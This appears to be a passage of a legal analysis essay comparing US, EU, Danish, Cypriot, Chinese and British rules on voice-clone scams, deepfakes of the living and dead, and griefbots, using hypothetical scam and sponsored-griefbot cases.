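The EU's AI Act relies on disclosure. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), although legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. Companies that offer a chatbot or voice agent must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

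Companies must also mark the output of their generators so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for generators already on the market. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives companies with customers in Europe good reason to comply, but a scammer can't disclose that a grandson's voice is artificial without ending the scam.

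### Protecting the living person copied

The grandson is also a victim, but he has lost no money, so he needs a right over his own voice. Tennessee gave its residents one in the ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The Act lets people sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice, or a simulation of it, available to the public without permission. They can also sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is making unauthorised copies of particular people. The second provision probably wouldn't cover a general voice-cloning service, because it has many lawful uses.

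The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right across the United States. Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas when the person they imitate complains. A licence to use someone's voice would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses.

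Denmark plans to restrict deepfakes through copyright law. The draft described in the European Commission's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) would make it illegal to publish a realistic imitation of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and would let people report such imitations to online platforms as illegal content. Denmark missed its planned start date of 1 July. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the government introduced a bill on 8 October. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

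Cyprus has enacted a shorter version of the Danish proposal. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, the law covers everyone's appearance, voice and "behavioural features", and lets people seek damages and court orders. The last of those terms might even apply to a chatbot that imitates how someone talks.

The American and Danish measures are both weak against phone scams because they deal with copies made available to the public. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* explains that the Danish draft covers neither the making of a deepfake nor imitations that stay private. A voice clone that only one grandfather hears would probably fall outside all of these measures.

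In guidelines for judges issued on 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court said that using a person's voice as training data without consent to generate a recognisable imitation infringes that person's rights. According to the wording in CCTV News' *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), the rule for faces applies only if someone uses and publishes the likeness, but the rule for voices has no such condition. A grandson whose voice was cloned in this way to deceive his grandfather over the phone could therefore have a claim before anyone made the call. An AI service provider can also be liable if someone notifies it of an infringement and it fails to act in time, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

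### The dead and their families

In the United States, publicity rights that survive death mostly protect the estates of famous people. California's last for 70 years and cover the use of a dead person's name, voice or likeness in products and advertising. Since January 2025 they have also covered digital replicas in films and sound recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. New York's last for 40 years, and in December 2025 the state tightened its requirement that heirs consent to commercial use.

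In both states, the general right applies only if the person's identity had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. The grandmother whom the woman in the opening example recreated sewed for a living, so unless her sewing made her unusually famous, her family has no such right to enforce. Even a film star's heirs might struggle to stop a fan from chatting in private with a bot that imitates the star, because a private conversation is neither an advertisement nor a film. Tennessee protects ordinary people too, but only for ten years after death unless someone keeps using the identity commercially. Its law still concerns public or commercial uses.

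The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to dead people's data, though member states may protect it themselves. The Danish draft and the Cypriot law would partly fill this gap by extending the new right for 50 years after death. Suharto died in 2008, so a similar law in Indonesia could have let his family object to the campaign video imitating him until 2058. But the Danish draft exempts private imitations, so it wouldn't cover most griefbots.

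China's highest court has issued guidelines on recreating the dead. Close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code if someone makes or uses a digital likeness of a dead person without authorisation and harms that person's name, image or reputation. The guidelines don't specify whose authorisation counts when the person left no instructions. A private griefbot that comforts one mourner might not be unlawful if it embarrasses nobody.

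Article 994 also gives the right to sue first to the dead person's spouse, children and parents. Other close relatives can sue only if none of them is alive. Under that rule, Christopher Pelkey's mother could have sued over the courtroom avatar his sister made if it had damaged his reputation. If their mother had made the avatar, his sister couldn't have sued, because their mother was alive.

### Users who depend on a simulated relative

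China came close to banning griefbots of older users' relatives. Article 13 of the draft rules in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. The ban would have covered living relatives as well as dead ones.

The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, dropped that ban. Providers must instead guide older users on healthy use, display safety warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules still ban virtual relatives, but only for minors. This would rule out the bot that a dying mother leaves for her eight-year-old son in the Cambridge researchers' second story.

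Several other duties address problems that griefbot users and researchers have described. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation, which would prevent a griefbot from begging the user to stay. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind users how long they have been talking. If it detects that a user is facing a major loss of property, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider that closes must give advance notice where it can, which would matter to customers of a service such as HereAfter.

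The rules also require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI, and a case in Nanjing shows why that can be difficult. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes an older woman speaking on a tablet to an AI recreation of her son and asking him to remember to call. She didn't know that he had died in a car accident a year earlier, so for her the recreation was a deceptive impersonation. The draft rules would have barred a company from offering it to her, while the final rules allow it but require the provider to tell her that it is AI, which might also mean telling her that her son is dead.

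In the United States, New York and California have laws on companion chatbots that would cover many griefbots, though neither was written for them. New York's law requires a reminder, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the companion isn't human. California's law requires a notice when a reasonable person might think the bot was human, and lets users sue if a violation harms them. IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes China's rules as one of the first comprehensive national policies on companion chatbots. Those rules and the court's guidelines on recreating the dead are together the closest thing to a law on griefbots.

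### A foreign caller with a grandson's voice

Suppose a man abroad clones the voice of a young man whose grandfather lives in Tennessee. He calls the grandfather, pretends to be the grandson and says he needs bail. An accomplice then joins the call, pretending to be a police officer.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Who could enforce it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud statute | Yes | Justice Department | Finding and extraditing the caller |
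| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Yes, if the clone calls his mobile | FCC, state attorneys general or the grandfather | An unknown defendant abroad |
| Caller-ID law | Only if the caller faked the number with intent to defraud | FCC or state attorneys general | The caller can rent a genuine number |
| FTC impersonation rule | To the fake officer, but not the fake grandson | FTC | The extension to individuals was never adopted |
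| ELVIS Act | Probably not | The grandson | Nobody made the voice public |

The impersonation rule prohibits posing as a policeman but not as someone's grandson, even though the grandson's voice is what made the grandfather listen. Adopting the extension would close that gap but wouldn't help anyone find the caller. The proposed liability for toolmakers could matter more, because a cloning company with an office and a bank account is easier to find. It might give companies a financial reason to replace tick-box consent checks, though it wouldn't affect downloadable models.

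Regulators can also enforce rules against phone companies. The FCC requires the company that brings a foreign call into the American network to help trace suspicious traffic and block illegal calls. This requirement works better against thousands of identical robocalls than against a single, carefully prepared call to one family.

The grandfather has little chance of getting his money back. Federal law generally makes a bank refund an electronic transfer that a customer didn't authorise, but he authorised this one. If he used a money-transfer company to send cash abroad, he can usually cancel within 30 minutes, provided nobody has collected it. Scammers can keep a victim on the phone for longer than that, as Deborah Del Mastro's callers did for five and a half hours.

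Since October 2024, banks in Britain have generally had to reimburse people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule applies even if the criminal isn't caught or no one can tell whether a voice was cloned. It doesn't cover payments sent abroad, so victims who send money overseas could still lose all of it.

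### A licensed griefbot that recommends a product

Now suppose the seamstress signed a licence before she died, allowing an American company to recreate her as a bot. Her granddaughter is an adult and knows the bot is AI. The bot tells her, in her grandmother's voice, that she looks tired and should order dinner from a delivery service that has paid the company.

The rights that protect the dead don't help here, because the grandmother agreed to the recreation and her identity had no commercial value. If the licence didn't mention advertising, her estate might sue the company for exceeding it, but only if someone in the family has the contract, can afford to sue and wants to. The NO FAKES Act would give the family a better argument, because it requires a licence to describe the intended uses.

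Telling the granddaughter that the bot is AI doesn't settle the matter either, because she still doesn't know that its advice is an advertisement. The FTC can act against hidden advertising as a deceptive practice, as can state attorneys general under their own consumer laws. The FTC's endorsement guides also say that an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and a woman who died before trying the service can't have an opinion of it. The company could reply that nobody believes a simulation has opinions, but users may still take its answers as a guide to the real person's opinions.

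If the company labels the message as sponsored, the case under American law becomes much harder. The granddaughter would know that the voice was artificial and that someone had paid for the recommendation. She might still order the dinner because it felt like her grandmother looking after her, and no federal rule clearly forbids a company from profiting from that feeling.

In Europe, the AI Act bans systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2025 and carries higher fines than the Act's transparency rules, but it only covers practices that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot imitating a dead relative is unlikely to meet that threshold by persuading someone to order a takeaway, but might if it persuades them to move their pension.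 The Act doesn't list grief as a vulnerability, though a regulator could try to treat it as part of a person's social situation. European consumer law could cover a hidden advertisement without proof of significant harm.

China's rules fit the case best. They forbid manipulating users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and they forbid sharing conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent. The second rule would restrict an avatar that asks about a favourite athlete and passes the answer to a sportswear company. But the fine in a serious case is only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. A successful company could treat that as a business expense. The regulators' power to shut the service down would be a greater threat, but it may not extend to providers abroad, since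 Latham & Watkins think the rules probably don't apply to them.

### Satire, art and the mourner's own choice

Laws against deepfakes can easily restrict parody as well. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then running for US president. California soon passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Kohls sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 for violating the right to free speech. Defenders of narrower laws can answer that the Constitution doesn't protect lies told to get someone's money, so that decision poses little threat to a ban on scam calls. A general right over one's likeness is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge.

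Denmark's draft law exempts satire, parody and social criticism, but not misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says that enforcement would run through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal online content, so platforms would often be the first to decide whether a deepfake is exempt. A platform risks liability if it leaves up an illegal deepfake, but loses almost nothing by deleting a parody. The Act entitles whoever posted it to reasons and an appeal, but the parody may no longer be topical by the time they win.

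Artists also worry about rights that last for decades after death. Heirs who control a politician's voice could refuse it to a critical film and license it to a flattering one. California exempts documentaries, satire and some biographical works from its rule on digital replicas, so film-makers can use a voice even if the heirs object. For obviously artistic or satirical work, the AI Act requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Neither rule fully satisfies relatives who feel that a convincing imitation of their father is different from an actor playing him.

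Some mourners would object to any rule that kept them from a griefbot. The dropped Chinese ban would have stopped a service from giving a 75-year-old widow a simulation of her husband but allowed it to give one to a 40-year-old widow. Age alone is a poor reason to treat them differently, and some of the griefbot users interviewed found comfort in the simulations. Supporters of the ban could reply that some older people are easier to isolate or defraud, but the duty to warn them and contact someone when their savings are at risk addresses that danger more directly.

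Requiring the dead person's prior consent would restrict mourners far more, since most people who have died never considered the question. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think companies should seek consent while people are alive, but that it would be unfeasible to ban griefbots of people who didn't give it. According to the University of Cambridge, they suggest asking whoever makes the bot whether they ever talked with the dead person about how that person would like to be remembered. They also want users to have a dignified way to retire a bot, perhaps with a digital funeral. These measures rely on the mourner's conscience and give no say to relatives who object to the bot.

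The argument that mourners can choose a simulation for themselves doesn't apply to the mother in Nanjing, because her relatives made that choice for her, thinking it kinder than telling her the truth. They may have been right about how badly the news would hurt her, and a court might hesitate to punish them for deceiving her. A company selling the service has less excuse, because it profits for as long as she believes her son is on the call.
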